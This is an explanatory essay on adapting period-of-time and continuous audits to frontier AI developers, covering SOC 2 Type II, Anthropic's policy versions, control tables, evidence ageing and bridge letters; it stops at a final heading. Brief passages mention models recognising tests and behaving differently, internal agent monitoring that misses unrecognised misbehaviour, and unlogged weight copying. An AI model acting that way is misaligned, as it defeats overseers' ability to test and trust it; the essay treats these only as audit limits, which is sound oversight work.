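# Period-of-Time and Continuous Assurance as Models for Verifying AI Developers

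## What period-of-time assurance is and why it is proposed for AI developers

In period-of-time assurance, an outside auditor examines whether an organisation's safeguards worked throughout a stated period, usually six to twelve months, and reports the result to people who depend on the organisation but cannot inspect it themselves. Companies that host software, run payrolls or store data for others commission these reports year after year, and some customers will not sign a contract without one. AI governance researchers have recently proposed something similar for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because outsiders have few ways to check whether those companies follow their published policies on handling dangerous capabilities in their models.

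### One control, checked four ways

A control is a step or mechanism meant to make sure that something happens or does not happen. For example, most offices have a rule that the IT department must close an employee's accounts within a day of the person leaving the firm, so that a former employee cannot log in and copy the customer list. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, use the word for any policy, process or technical measure that modifies risk, so a locked door and a manager's signature both count.

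Suppose an auditor writes a point-in-time report on the leaver rule as of 30 June. She reads the rule, finds out who is responsible for it, and checks whether the personnel system alerts the IT department when someone resigns. If all of this is in order, she concludes that the control was suitably designed and in place on 30 June. Her report does not cover whether it worked for people who left in March.

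For a period-of-time report covering, say, January to December, the auditor gets the list of everyone who left in those twelve months, samples it, and compares each leaving date with the time the account was closed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people left, she tests 25, and she finds one account that stayed open for nine days after the person left. These tests give her evidence of operating effectiveness, which means whether the control worked as designed each time it should have during the period, and readers of her report can see the late closure.

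Accountants call the two reports Type I and Type II, or Type 1 and Type 2. The names come from SOC 2, an examination of a service company's controls over security and related matters, which certified public accountants carry out under the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Chris Halterman, who chaired an AICPA task force in this field, explained the difference in the Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011). He wrote that suitably designed controls can meet the benchmarks if they operate effectively, while controls that operate effectively do meet them. A Type II report contains everything in a Type I report, plus the auditor's tests and their results. According to Deloitte's *Providing Assurance through SOC Reports*, firms mostly commission a Type I report only in their first year and then move to Type II.

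Another reason to prefer assurance over a period is the worry Homewood and colleagues raise about "review-time behavior", where staff change their habits around an expected visit. A firm can tidy up for 30 June more easily than for a sample that the auditor draws from every departure in the year.

Neither report helps much on the day of the slip, though. If the account stayed open in March, the customer may not hear of it until the following winter. Under continuous monitoring, the company checks its list of departed employees against its open accounts, say every week, and closes any that should have been closed. Under continuous auditing, an automated audit test makes the same check at or soon after each departure, and the result goes to an auditor. The same software could do both jobs, and people often confuse the two, but management is responsible for monitoring its own work, while an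 auditor tests someone else's. The distinction matters to outsiders because if no independent person reviews the monitoring, they have only the company's word for the results.

### Who vouches for what, and how firmly

The company runs the controls, and an auditor tests them. The auditor must be independent of the company. The reader relies on the result, and in SOC 2 the reader is usually a customer, a business partner or a regulator.

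The company's management first writes an assertion, a formal claim that its description of the system is accurate, that the controls were suitably designed and, in a Type II report, that they worked throughout the period. Management also chooses which services the report covers and how long the period runs. The auditor then judges the assertion against criteria, the benchmarks for the controls. The company writes its own controls, but in SOC 2 the criteria come from the AICPA. They cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and only security is compulsory. Deloitte counts 33 security criteria, including eight on physical and electronic access, which cover the leaver rule.

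The auditor's conclusion is called an opinion, and it can take four forms. An unqualified opinion means she found that the company met the criteria. A qualified opinion includes an exception for a stated matter. An adverse opinion means she found that the company did not meet the criteria. In a disclaimer, she declines to give a conclusion, typically because she could not get enough evidence.

Auditors distinguish two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely and states that, in her opinion, the controls worked. For limited assurance, she does much less, mostly asking questions and checking whether the answers are consistent, and concludes only that nothing came to her attention to suggest that the controls failed. A SOC 2 examination aims at reasonable assurance, but the phrase also applies to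 the controls themselves. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, a reference table of what each report contains, the controls have to provide "reasonable assurance" that the company met its commitments to customers. A clean Type II report therefore means that an auditor is reasonably sure about controls that make a good outcome reasonably likely. The auditor could still be wrong about the controls, or the controls could work and the company could still miss a commitment, and the standard wording doesn't put a number on either possibility.

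AI researchers have borrowed some of this vocabulary and changed its meaning. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, "limited assurance", involves a few weeks' work on a particular system, and the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. At the next level, "moderate assurance", the auditor spends months gathering direct evidence and relies mainly on that. They consider the top two levels out of reach for now. The labels are specific to their scale, and they accept that the lowest level would not qualify as an audit under some other fields' standards. A reader who sees "limited assurance" in a report on an AI company should check which meaning the auditor intended.

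### Where the existing regimes come from

SOC 2 grew out of the misuse of an older AICPA standard, SAS 70, which covered service firms, such as payroll processors, whose work fed into their customers' financial statements. Customers kept asking for SAS 70 reports on subjects the standard had never addressed, such as privacy. As Journal of Accountancy explained in 2011, the AICPA responded with a family of reports, including SOC 2 for security and related subjects. Demand for SOC 2 rose 49% between 2018 and 2020, according to an AICPA survey cited by Deloitte.

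The US government set up FedRAMP the same year so that a cloud service could go through one security assessment that many federal agencies would reuse, with the provider supplying fresh evidence afterwards. Continuous auditing is older than both. In 1991, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories described a system for auditing a large billing operation while it ran, instead of months later.

None of the three had AI in view.

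### What AI developers have promised

An auditor would hold an AI company to its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards it applies at each level. These frameworks concentrate on catastrophes, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or loss of human control over a system. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies with such a framework in May 2025. The frameworks include technical commitments, such as running certain tests and applying certain protections once a model crosses a threshold, and organisational ones, such as who decides on a release, who may overrule them, and which outsiders get access.

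OpenAI's framework includes several organisational commitments, some of which are quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores such documents. OpenAI says it will have outside auditors check its security controls "regularly". It will also work with outside parties to stress-test its safeguards if it judges that a deployment warrants it and if high-quality testing is available. A board committee can review decisions and require reports from management, and the board can reverse decisions.

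These promises would give an auditor very different amounts to check. She could establish whether the security audits took place, though "regularly" sets no interval. She could also check that someone made and recorded a judgement about outside stress-testing for each deployment, but a company that decided against it every time would have kept its promise. The board may reverse a decision but is not required to, so a year in which it never did would break no promise.

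By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commission outside reviews of their compliance with their own frameworks. Developers revise these frameworks, so anyone who audits a whole year has to know which version was in force on each day.

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which assess whether a company did what its framework requires, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it would be enough to keep the risk acceptable. Period-of-time reports suit compliance reviews. A company with a weak framework could receive a clean report, just as a firm that gives itself a month to close departing employees' accounts could meet its own deadline every time. In SOC 2, outside criteria offer some protection against this. AI has no such criteria yet, at least none that Brundage and colleagues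 considered in January 2026 to be both widely accepted and detailed enough to audit against.

The readers of such a report would include customers and governments, but also the company's own board and staff, many of whom cannot see whether colleagues in another department follow the policy. Rival developers might have the strongest interest. Some frameworks define acceptable risk relative to what competitors have already deployed, so one company's lapse can loosen another's rules.

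### Seven weeks against twelve months

The case for covering a period rests largely on how fast new models arrive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one measure of language models' ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. At that rate, a yearly audit would span about seven changes of leader.

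That comparison is a bit rough. Epoch AI counts any rise in a model's estimated score as a change of leader, even when the gap is within the margin of error, and says that a stricter rule would moderately lengthen several of the leads. It also pools all developers, while an auditor works for one company at a time. But individual companies seem to release models at least as often. Epoch AI lists at least nine models that Anthropic released between 5 August 2025 and 9 June 2026, or one every five and a half weeks on average. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 between August 2025 and April 2026, with four numbered versions in between. Not all of these models were more capable than their predecessors (Anthropic's nine include a small, cheap model), but each was a new product that a customer might reasonably want information about.

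Nobody seems to be proposing a full audit for each. Even the most thorough of the three packages that Homewood and colleagues sketch has a review only every 12 months, because they reason that more frequent reviews may not be worth the cost. For companies of this size, time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a lowest-level engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000, with very high uncertainty, and a second-level one $1 million or more. The second-level engagement would also take several months, by which time the developer may well have replaced the model the auditors started with.

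Period-of-time assurance can still work for AI developers because a new model does not undo everything an auditor has learned. The leaver rule works the same way the day after a release as the day before, and so, in principle, does a rule that no model ships until the safety team has signed off. Evidence about how one model behaves ages quickly, and Brundage and colleagues think a conclusion that was accurate when the auditor reached it can become misleading within days or weeks. They would therefore review slow-changing things such as governance once or twice a year, review releases and serious incidents as they happen, and leave whatever changes fastest to automated monitoring. An auditor reporting on a period would be testing the company's routine practices, which ought to last longer than any model, although this is less safe to assume of a developer that reorganises its safety team twice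 a year.

Most outside assessors of AI today work from public information and publicly available products, according to Brundage and colleagues. A few test models before release, and government institutes in Britain and the United States have found safety problems this way that developers then fixed. At the lowest of the four assurance levels, an evaluator might report that in three weeks of testing she found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That finding is useful, but it covers only one system as it stood in those three weeks. The evaluator could not have detected a gap between the company's paperwork and its practice, or a system that the company never mentioned to her. Models that a company uses only internally may get no such test. Anyone who commissions, carries out or relies on a longer engagement should be able to say what an outsider would learn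 from a report covering a whole period that a pre-release test of one model could not have shown.

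## Turning a safety framework into controls an auditor can test

To report on a whole year, an auditor needs a list of what should have happened during it. Safety frameworks rarely contain one. They mix routines, such as publishing a report every few months, with ambitions and with opinions about how much risk remains, and someone has to separate these before testing can start. Accountants who do SOC 2 work have an established way of handling a milder version of this problem.

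### How SOC 2 gets from a promise to a test

The company chooses a service for the auditor to examine, such as a payroll product, and then writes a system description that sets out what the service includes and where it ends. The AICPA has separate criteria for this document, and *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019), a guide by the accounting firm Plante Moran, lists nine. One requires the company to disclose its main commitments to customers, and another requires it to disclose incidents. The description also matches the company's controls to the criteria they serve, and Linford & Co, an audit firm, expects this part to have the most content.

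The criteria for the controls are fairly general. One calls for a company to remove access that people should no longer have, and the leaver rule is one company's way of doing that.

An auditor can test a control only if it has an owner, a trigger and a record. For a rule that departing employees' accounts must be closed, the owner is the IT department, the trigger is the employee's departure, and the record is the time stamp on the closed account. The trigger determines how many times the control should have operated. OpenAI's promise of "regular" security audits does not specify that number.

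Under the professional standards quoted in AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), criteria are suitable by definition if they come from a body designated by the AICPA's council, as these do. The auditor must decide whether any other criteria, including an AI developer's own policy, are relevant, objective, measurable and complete. Parts of such a policy would probably not be measurable. Homewood and colleagues note that OpenAI called the risk thresholds in its first framework "speculative". They also quote a clause saying that Anthropic "may" ask outside experts for input before a final decision. That clause is as hard to break as OpenAI's promise on stress-testing. They suggest replacing such clauses with if-then commitments that specify when the company must consult someone.

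### What the developers' existing audits cover

Large AI developers already commission outside audits of their security. Anthropic holds a certificate for ISO 27001, an information security standard, and Homewood and colleagues note that both Anthropic and OpenAI share some detailed results with selected outsiders under non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* also lists a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A SOC 2 audit produces an examination report rather than a certificate, as arc42's *SOC 2* explains, and readers have to open the report to find out what the auditor examined.

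None of the five SOC 2 categories concerns dangerous capabilities. A customer can learn from a SOC 2 report on a chatbot whether the company protects uploaded documents, but not whether anyone tested the model for its ability to help build a weapon. The security criteria on access could cover a model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy to steal the trained model, but only if the company's system description includes the computers that store them. A description limited to the customer-facing product might leave out the research computers where staff train new models.

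Members of the public usually cannot check what a SOC 2 audit covered, because technology companies tend to advertise that they have a report but show the text only under a non-disclosure agreement. A customer who has the report should check whether its system description includes the weights, the research staff and any AI agents the company runs internally, and should assume that the auditor did not test anything the description leaves out.

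A company could ask its auditor to go further. *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, a guide from the security firm Bright Defense, mentions the "SOC 2+" examination, in which the auditor maps the controls to an additional framework, usually an established one such as the US health privacy rules. A safety framework could in principle serve as the additional framework, but the auditor would still have to decide whether it was suitable as a set of criteria.

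### Choosing the document and drawing the boundary

Even at one company, it may not be obvious which document to audit. Anthropic's safety framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July 2026. The company also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that it describes as "not hard commitments", and publishes Risk Reports on its models every three to six months. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to act as described or to track and report noteworthy deviations. The Risk Reports therefore contain promises too, often more specific than those in the policy.

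Anthropic has separate compliance frameworks for laws such as California's SB 53. In his October 2026 commentary *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that the company's "frontier compliance framework" is weaker than its policy and contains no binding provisions on internal deployments. If Calvin is right, an auditor working from that framework could issue a clean report even if Anthropic had broken its policy. Whoever commissions the audit should name the documents it covers, and for Anthropic it would make sense to include both the policy and the safeguards described in the Risk Reports.

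The boundary of each Risk Report includes every publicly deployed model as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It includes internally deployed models only if Anthropic has determined that they could pose certain risks significantly greater than those of models it has already reported on. Anthropic itself therefore decides which internal models are covered. An auditor would want a full list of models from the computing records, just as she takes the list of departed employees from payroll and not from the IT department that closes their accounts.

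The auditor also has to decide whose use of the models the audit covers. Contractors are easy to forget, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that an auditor would probably have missed by sampling only customers' conversations.

### Six controls

The table below turns six of Anthropic's stated practices into controls. Four come from version 3.4 of the policy, and the monitoring of agents comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The weight-access control comes from a list of security plans from October 2024, which Anthropic called non-binding but still carries on its page about the policy (Anthropic, 2026). An auditor would first have to ask whether that control is in force. Anthropic does not specify an owner and a record for every practice, so some entries are suggestions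 of what an auditor might ask for. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy.

| Control | Owner and trigger | Evidence | What the auditor cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed | Responsible Scaling Officer; each public release | List of releases, evaluation logs, the recorded decision on "significantly", publication date | Whether the evaluations brought out everything the model can do |
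| The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report | Both officers; each finished draft | Dated approvals, and the internal feedback they had in front of them | How carefully they read it, or whether they would ever have refused |
| Software screens what AI agents do inside the company, and staff follow up alerts | Security team; each agent session | Session logs matched against monitoring logs, alert records, results of planted test cases | Misbehaviour of a kind that the software does not recognise |
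| Staff get only temporary access to model weights, with a stated reason and a colleague's approval | Security team; each request | Storage logs matched against approvals and expiry times | Copying by a route that leaves no log entry |
| Anthropic investigates staff reports of possible breaches of the policy and updates the board every quarter | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; each report and each quarter | Case register, written findings, board papers | Breaches that nobody reported |
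| The board approves each change to the policy, and Anthropic publishes the new text by its effective date | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; each change | Board minutes, dated web page, change log | Whether the new text is better than the old one |

To test the control in the weight-access row, the auditor should start from the storage system's log of every access during the year, draw her sample from it, and look for the approval behind each one. If she started from the approvals and looked for matching log entries, she would only find access that somebody had approved.

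The monitoring row is too vague to test as worded. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had expanded its monitoring to cover "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents. The auditor needs a list of the forms that are not covered. She also needs the date of the expansion, because she can hold the company only to the narrower control before then.

Homewood and colleagues work through an invented example in which the objective is that a safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, "remains accurate after the deployment of the model". They list five controls, including two designated safety-case monitors, a quarterly review of the threats and a meeting after each release. A reviewer marks each control yes or no. All five could get a yes while the safety case was wrong, because staff could attend every meeting and still overlook a new fact that undermines the safety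 case.

### Procedures and judgements

Anthropic will commission a third party about once a year, under version 3.4 of its policy, to review whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review will not address "substantive outcomes". Sign-offs, deadlines and notifications leave dated records that an auditor can test. A statement such as "the risk is very low" is a judgement, and an auditor can test only part of the basis for it.

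METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a review of one such judgement. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not with the case for it, which rested partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the report alone, but it was persuaded by evidence that had arrived since the model's release, including its own evaluations.

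If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved that report as the policy requires, a purely procedural review would have recorded no exception. METR also found that Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted one missing answer as negative. An auditor with no knowledge of AI could have caught that by comparing the summary with the responses. Auditors can therefore check the facts a judgement cites as well as confirm that someone signed it, even though they cannot say whether those facts justify the conclusion.

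Some judgements rest on very little that an auditor could check. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but raised it to reflect uncertainty after recent incidents. The increase may well have been sensible, and an auditor could confirm that someone recorded the reason for it, but she would have no standard for calling either rating an exception.

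A procedure is harder to audit when it depends on a measurement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer may release a model only if it scores below 20% on a test of knowledge useful for making a pathogen. The company releases ten models in a year, each with a score below 20% and a sign-off dated before the release. The auditor finds no exceptions and concludes that the control operated effectively. But if the testers gave the models poor instructions, or allowed one attempt at questions the models could have answered correctly within ten, some of the true scores might have been 40%, and the control would have let dangerous models through even though the company followed it every time.

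Something like the first half of this has happened. In October 2024, reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated those abilities was low. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

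The thresholds can be as imprecise as the scores. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it determined that the model had not reached the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

A developer can also write controls over its evaluations. It could require particular techniques for every test, have a second team rerun some of the tests, and check that each test detects the ability in a model known to have it. An auditor can test these controls in the ordinary way. The controls would make an invalid result less likely, but whether a good score on a written test means that a model could help someone in a real laboratory is a scientific question. The auditor should either bring in specialists to address it or state that her opinion does not cover it.

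### Homewood and colleagues' proposal

Homewood and colleagues devote much of their paper to who could do all this and with what access, listing options and assessing each one.

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm that could serve as the reviewer. The Big Four accounting firms have experience with compliance reviews and handling secrets but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research have strong technical knowledge but no record of compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a more ambitious company hire one of the Big Four with an evaluation firm as subcontractor, though this makes the contract more complicated and creates some confusion over who is responsible for the result.

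They sort the evidence into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how the company means to govern itself. Procedural sources include approval emails and internal reports. Operational sources include staff interviews and watching a process from start to finish, and technical sources include system logs, evaluation results and the reviewer's own tests. The sources a reviewer can see affect which of the six controls above she can test. In their "minimalist" package she sees only structural sources, which might be enough to check changes to the policy and quarterly updates to the board. Testing weight access or the monitoring of agents requires technical sources, which only the "comprehensive" package includes.

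A reviewer can grade the framework's commitments as written, turn them into controls, or rate the maturity of each process on a five-step scale. Grading takes little effort but leaves a lot to the reviewer's interpretation. Controls give staff something definite to follow, but they take more work to write and may be too rigid when new risks appear. According to the paper, maturity ratings probably go beyond what a compliance review needs.

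Disclosure can range from nothing to a detailed public report. For the comprehensive package, they propose that the company publish a summary and give fuller results to customers, industry bodies and governments under confidentiality agreements. They suggest that the reviewer write the summary, since readers might suspect the company of leaving out bad news.

The paper argues that reviews should improve compliance, partly because people tend to work more carefully when they expect an audit and partly because employees may tell a reviewer things they have not told their managers. But employees may also hold back, for fear of retaliation or because a delayed release would cost them money, and reviewers may go easy on a large client they want to keep. Giving outsiders access to sensitive material is also a security risk. The paper cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third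 parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Nearly all of this evidence comes from other industries. It makes the proposal plausible, but how well such a review would work at an AI company was still a guess when the paper was written.

### When the policy changes during the year

SOC 2 criteria change slowly. The current security criteria date from 2017, and the last revision, in 2022, changed only the guidance on applying them. Anthropic's policy changed much faster. Version 2.2 was in force at the start of 2026, and five more versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July.

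Most of those changes were small, but the February one was not. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops that unconditional promise and separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the world could end up less safe. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published with the announcement, acknowledges a move away from "hard commitments" and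 points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

An auditor reporting on January to December 2026 could split the year at 24 February. She would use version 2.2 as her criteria for the first 54 days and version 3.0 and its successors for the rest, and give a conclusion on each part. She could test a control that carried over, such as the Responsible Scaling Officer's role, across the whole year. She would test a control that Anthropic dropped only up to 23 February, and her report should list it with the date it ended. Otherwise a reader might see no exceptions on pausing and conclude that the company had kept that commitment all year. If a dropped control never had occasion to operate in those 54 days, the report should state that.

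METR has already reviewed two versions of the same document, though this covered a single report, not a period of time. METR (2026) published one review of the 11 February text of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 and another of the 3 March text, with an appendix on the differences between them. It did the same for its review of the automated research section, and advised readers to refer to the original review, which covered the report as METR first received it. Readers can see from the two reviews what Anthropic changed after outside scrutiny.

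The smaller revisions need the same care. Until July, for instance, Anthropic had to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance, but version 3.4 requires it to share them with at least 200 employees. An auditor who applied the newer rule to a report from the spring could miss a breach.

She should also check what happened just before each change. In 2024 Anthropic completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and in the next version of the policy it extended the interval to six months. The company disclosed the delay itself and explained that the shorter deadline had led to rushed testing, which is a reasonable ground for the change. But the evaluations were late under the version then in force, and an auditor's report for the period should record them as late.

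Developers sometimes tighten their standards outside the policy. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a blog post that the company had raised the safety and security standards it required before training its next generation of models. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that this delayed the start of training from November to January. If Anthropic wanted credit for the higher standards in an audit of 2026, management would have to write them down in enough detail to test, with the date they took effect, and include them in the assertion.

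## Setting the period and covering the time between reports

Once a company has controls that an auditor can test, its management chooses the period the report will cover. Most Type II periods last six or twelve months, though some companies start with three.

### Three, six or twelve months

The period has to be long enough for each control to operate. The leaver rule produces evidence in almost any quarter because people leave often, but many of the things an AI developer promises to do happen much less frequently. The table below shows how many instances of each an auditor could expect to find, based on Anthropic's stated intervals and its recent pace of releases.

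| What should happen | In three months | In six months | In twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic decides whether a newly released model needs a risk analysis | about 2 times | about 5 times | about 9 times |
| Executives update the board on reported breaches of the policy | once | twice | 4 times |
| Anthropic publishes a Risk Report | once or not at all | once or twice | 2 to 4 times |
| A third party reviews compliance with the main procedural commitments | once or not at all | once or not at all | once |

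A short period can also make an unreliable control look reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer skips the safety sign-off on one release in ten, at random, and that the auditor checks every release. Her chance of finding at least one skipped sign-off among n releases is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 19% for the two releases in a three-month period, 41% for five releases, and 61% for the nine in a twelve-month period. Even over twelve months, she would find no skipped sign-offs about four times in ten.

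ANS Group, a British cloud-hosting company, has published three consecutive SOC 2 reports on its website. Its *Type 2 SOC 2* (2023) covers six months, while its *Type 2 SOC 2* (2024) and *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) cover twelve months each. Both twelve-month reports have a section for management's responses to exceptions, and the six-month report does not. The longer periods may have given the auditor more chances to find exceptions, or ANS's controls may have worsened after 2023, but three reports from one firm are too few to tell.

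The main argument for short periods is speed. A company that wants its first report quickly can have one covering January to March by early summer, while a report on the full year would not arrive until the following spring. But if management can pick any three months, it can pick a quiet quarter with no major release.

Shorter periods cost more per year. For every report, whatever the length of the period, management has to update the system description and write an assertion, and the auditor has to plan her work and write an opinion. Suppose this fixed work costs $200,000 per report and testing a year of events costs $400,000 (both figures are invented). One report a year would then cost $600,000, two $800,000, and four $1.2 million. The company's staff also have to find the records and answer the auditor's questions, and at an AI developer many of those staff would be the people who run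 the safety tests.

### How old the evidence gets

Suppose reports come every T days and each one appears L days (the report lag) after its period ends. On the day a report appears, its newest evidence is L days old, and that evidence ages until the next report replaces it T days later. A reader's newest evidence is therefore between L and L + T days old. For someone who looks on a random day, the average is L + T/2.

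ANS's 2023–24 period ended on 31 July 2024, and management's assertion and the auditor's report are both dated 4 November 2024, a lag of 96 days. If reports came a year apart with the same lag, the newest evidence in each would be 461 days old when the next one arrived. ANS's customers had to rely on the 2023 report until its newest evidence was 462 days old. The report after the 2024 one came slightly faster, so they had to rely on the 2024 report until its newest evidence was 439 days old.

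The same range describes how long a failure can go unreported to readers. If one of ANS's controls failed on 1 August 2023, the first day of the 2023–24 period, customers could not have read about it in an audit report until 461 days later. If it failed on the last day, they would have waited 96 days.

| Schedule | Interval (T) | Lag (L) | Age of newest evidence | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
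| Yearly, with ANS's 2024 lag | 365 days | 96 days | 96 to 461 days | 279 days |
| Yearly, with a short lag | 365 days | 30 days | 30 to 395 days | 213 days |
| Every six months, with ANS's 2023 lag | 182 days | 46 days | 46 to 228 days | 137 days |
| Quarterly, with ANS's 2024 lag | 91 days | 96 days | 96 to 187 days | 142 days |
| Quarterly, with a short lag | 91 days | 30 days | 30 to 121 days | 76 days |

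Shortening the interval between reports helps the most. If ANS had cut its lag from 96 days to 30 and kept its yearly reports, the worst case would have dropped from 461 days to 395. Quarterly reports with the 96-day lag would have cut it to 187 days, but that schedule would be awkward to run because each quarter would end before the report on the previous one came out. The 30-day lag in the last row is optimistic, since the shortest of ANS's three lags was 46 days, for a six-month period.

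The interval between reports can differ from the length of the period. An auditor could report every quarter on the previous twelve months, testing only the newest quarter and carrying over her results for the other three. With the 30-day lag, readers would get evidence that was at most 121 days old, and they would still see results for controls that operate once a year. The company would have to pay for four opinions a year, and the auditor would need to check that nothing she learned later had undermined her earlier results.

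An AI developer can replace its policy before the report on it comes out. Suppose an auditor had examined Anthropic's compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy during 2025 and taken 96 days to report. The report would have come out on 6 April 2026, six weeks after version 3.0 replaced the text she had tested and dropped the unconditional promise to pause. Anyone reading it that day could easily have thought the promise still stood. A quarterly report with a 30-day lag would have covered the change by the end of April. New models would also come out before each report. A year plus a 96-day lag is 461 days, enough for about nine changes of leading model at Epoch AI's median of seven weeks each. A quarter plus a 30-day lag is about 121 days, enough for two or three.

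### Bridge letters

A customer who wants something more recent than the last report can ask for a bridge letter, in which management describes any significant changes to its controls since the period ended or states that there have been none. By convention, such letters cover about three months at most. In 2024, ANS's lag was long enough that those three months would have passed before its customers had the report.

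A bridge letter carries no assurance because no auditor has tested anything in it. Nor can the auditor extend her opinion to the later months, because she has done no work on them. All three ANS reports include a standard warning that conditions may later change, or that people may follow the procedures less well than they did.

Management can also make false statements in good faith. If the IT department in the leaver example had not noticed the late closure, management could have written that all its controls were working. A bridge letter can tell customers about changes that management knows of, such as a new head of security (ANS's 2024 and 2025 assertions name different general managers of security), but it is much less likely to reveal that a control has stopped working without management noticing.

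An AI developer's letter covering the time between reports would be more useful if it gave dated facts: which models the company released or began using internally, which version of the safety framework applied on which days, which controls it added or dropped, and what incidents it had. Readers would learn very little from a statement that "nothing material has changed" at a company that releases a model every five or six weeks. Outsiders could check the releases and the published framework against public records, and the auditor could check the rest at the next audit. If the auditor did this every year and reported any errors in the letter, management would have a reason to write it carefully.

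### Periods that follow one another without a gap

ANS chose to have its three periods run from 1 February 2023 to 31 July 2025 without a gap. A company that left two months between its periods could still receive two clean reports, and a reader who did not compare the dates might not notice that nobody had examined those months.

Certificate authorities, the companies that issue the digital certificates web browsers use to check that a site is genuine, do not have that choice. They follow rules written by the CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and browser makers. The current version, *Latest Baseline Requirements*, dates from June 2026. It divides the whole time in which an authority issues certificates into an "unbroken sequence of audit periods", none longer than a year. The authority must publish an audit report, giving the start and end dates of the period, within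 three months of the period's end. If the report is late, the authority must provide an explanatory letter signed by the auditor. The rules have force because browser makers adopt them and can stop trusting an authority that does not comply.

These rules prevent gaps, but the evidence can still get old. If an authority used the full year and the full three months, its readers would be relying on evidence up to about 457 days old, almost exactly ANS's worst case. To cover the time between reports, an authority must also audit itself at least quarterly, on a random sample of at least 3% of the certificates issued since the previous sample. Its own staff can do this work, so readers have only the authority's word for the results until the outside audit.

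Certificates now last for less time than the year between reports. Since March 2026 a new certificate may last no more than 200 days, and from March 2029 the limit will be 47 days, which is about as long as the median leading AI model stays in the lead. Most of the certificates covered by a yearly report will then have expired before anyone reads it. The report will still be useful because it is mainly evidence of how the authority issues certificates, which the authority will still be doing. A report on an AI developer's release procedures would likewise stay useful after the models it covered had been replaced, because the developer would still be releasing new ones.

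Most audits of certificate authorities follow either a European standard or WebTrust, which once tried a much shorter interval between examinations. WebTrust began in the late 1990s as a seal that online shops could display after an accountant had examined them, and the accountant had to return every few months to renew it. Few shops bought the seal, and the accounting institutes behind it later allowed longer intervals. Cost was probably a large part of the problem, since a small shop had to pay for several visits a year to earn a logo that many of its customers did not recognise. Certificate authorities have a much stronger reason to pay, because browsers will not accept their certificates without an audit.

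Certificates under AIUC-1, a standard launched in 2025 by a company that insures AI agents, last a year, but outside testers must repeat the technical tests of the agent at least every quarter. AIUC-1 is meant for businesses that sell AI agents, so a certificate would not show whether the developer of the underlying model had kept to its safety framework. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar combination of long and short intervals for AI companies.

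### The intervals that law now sets

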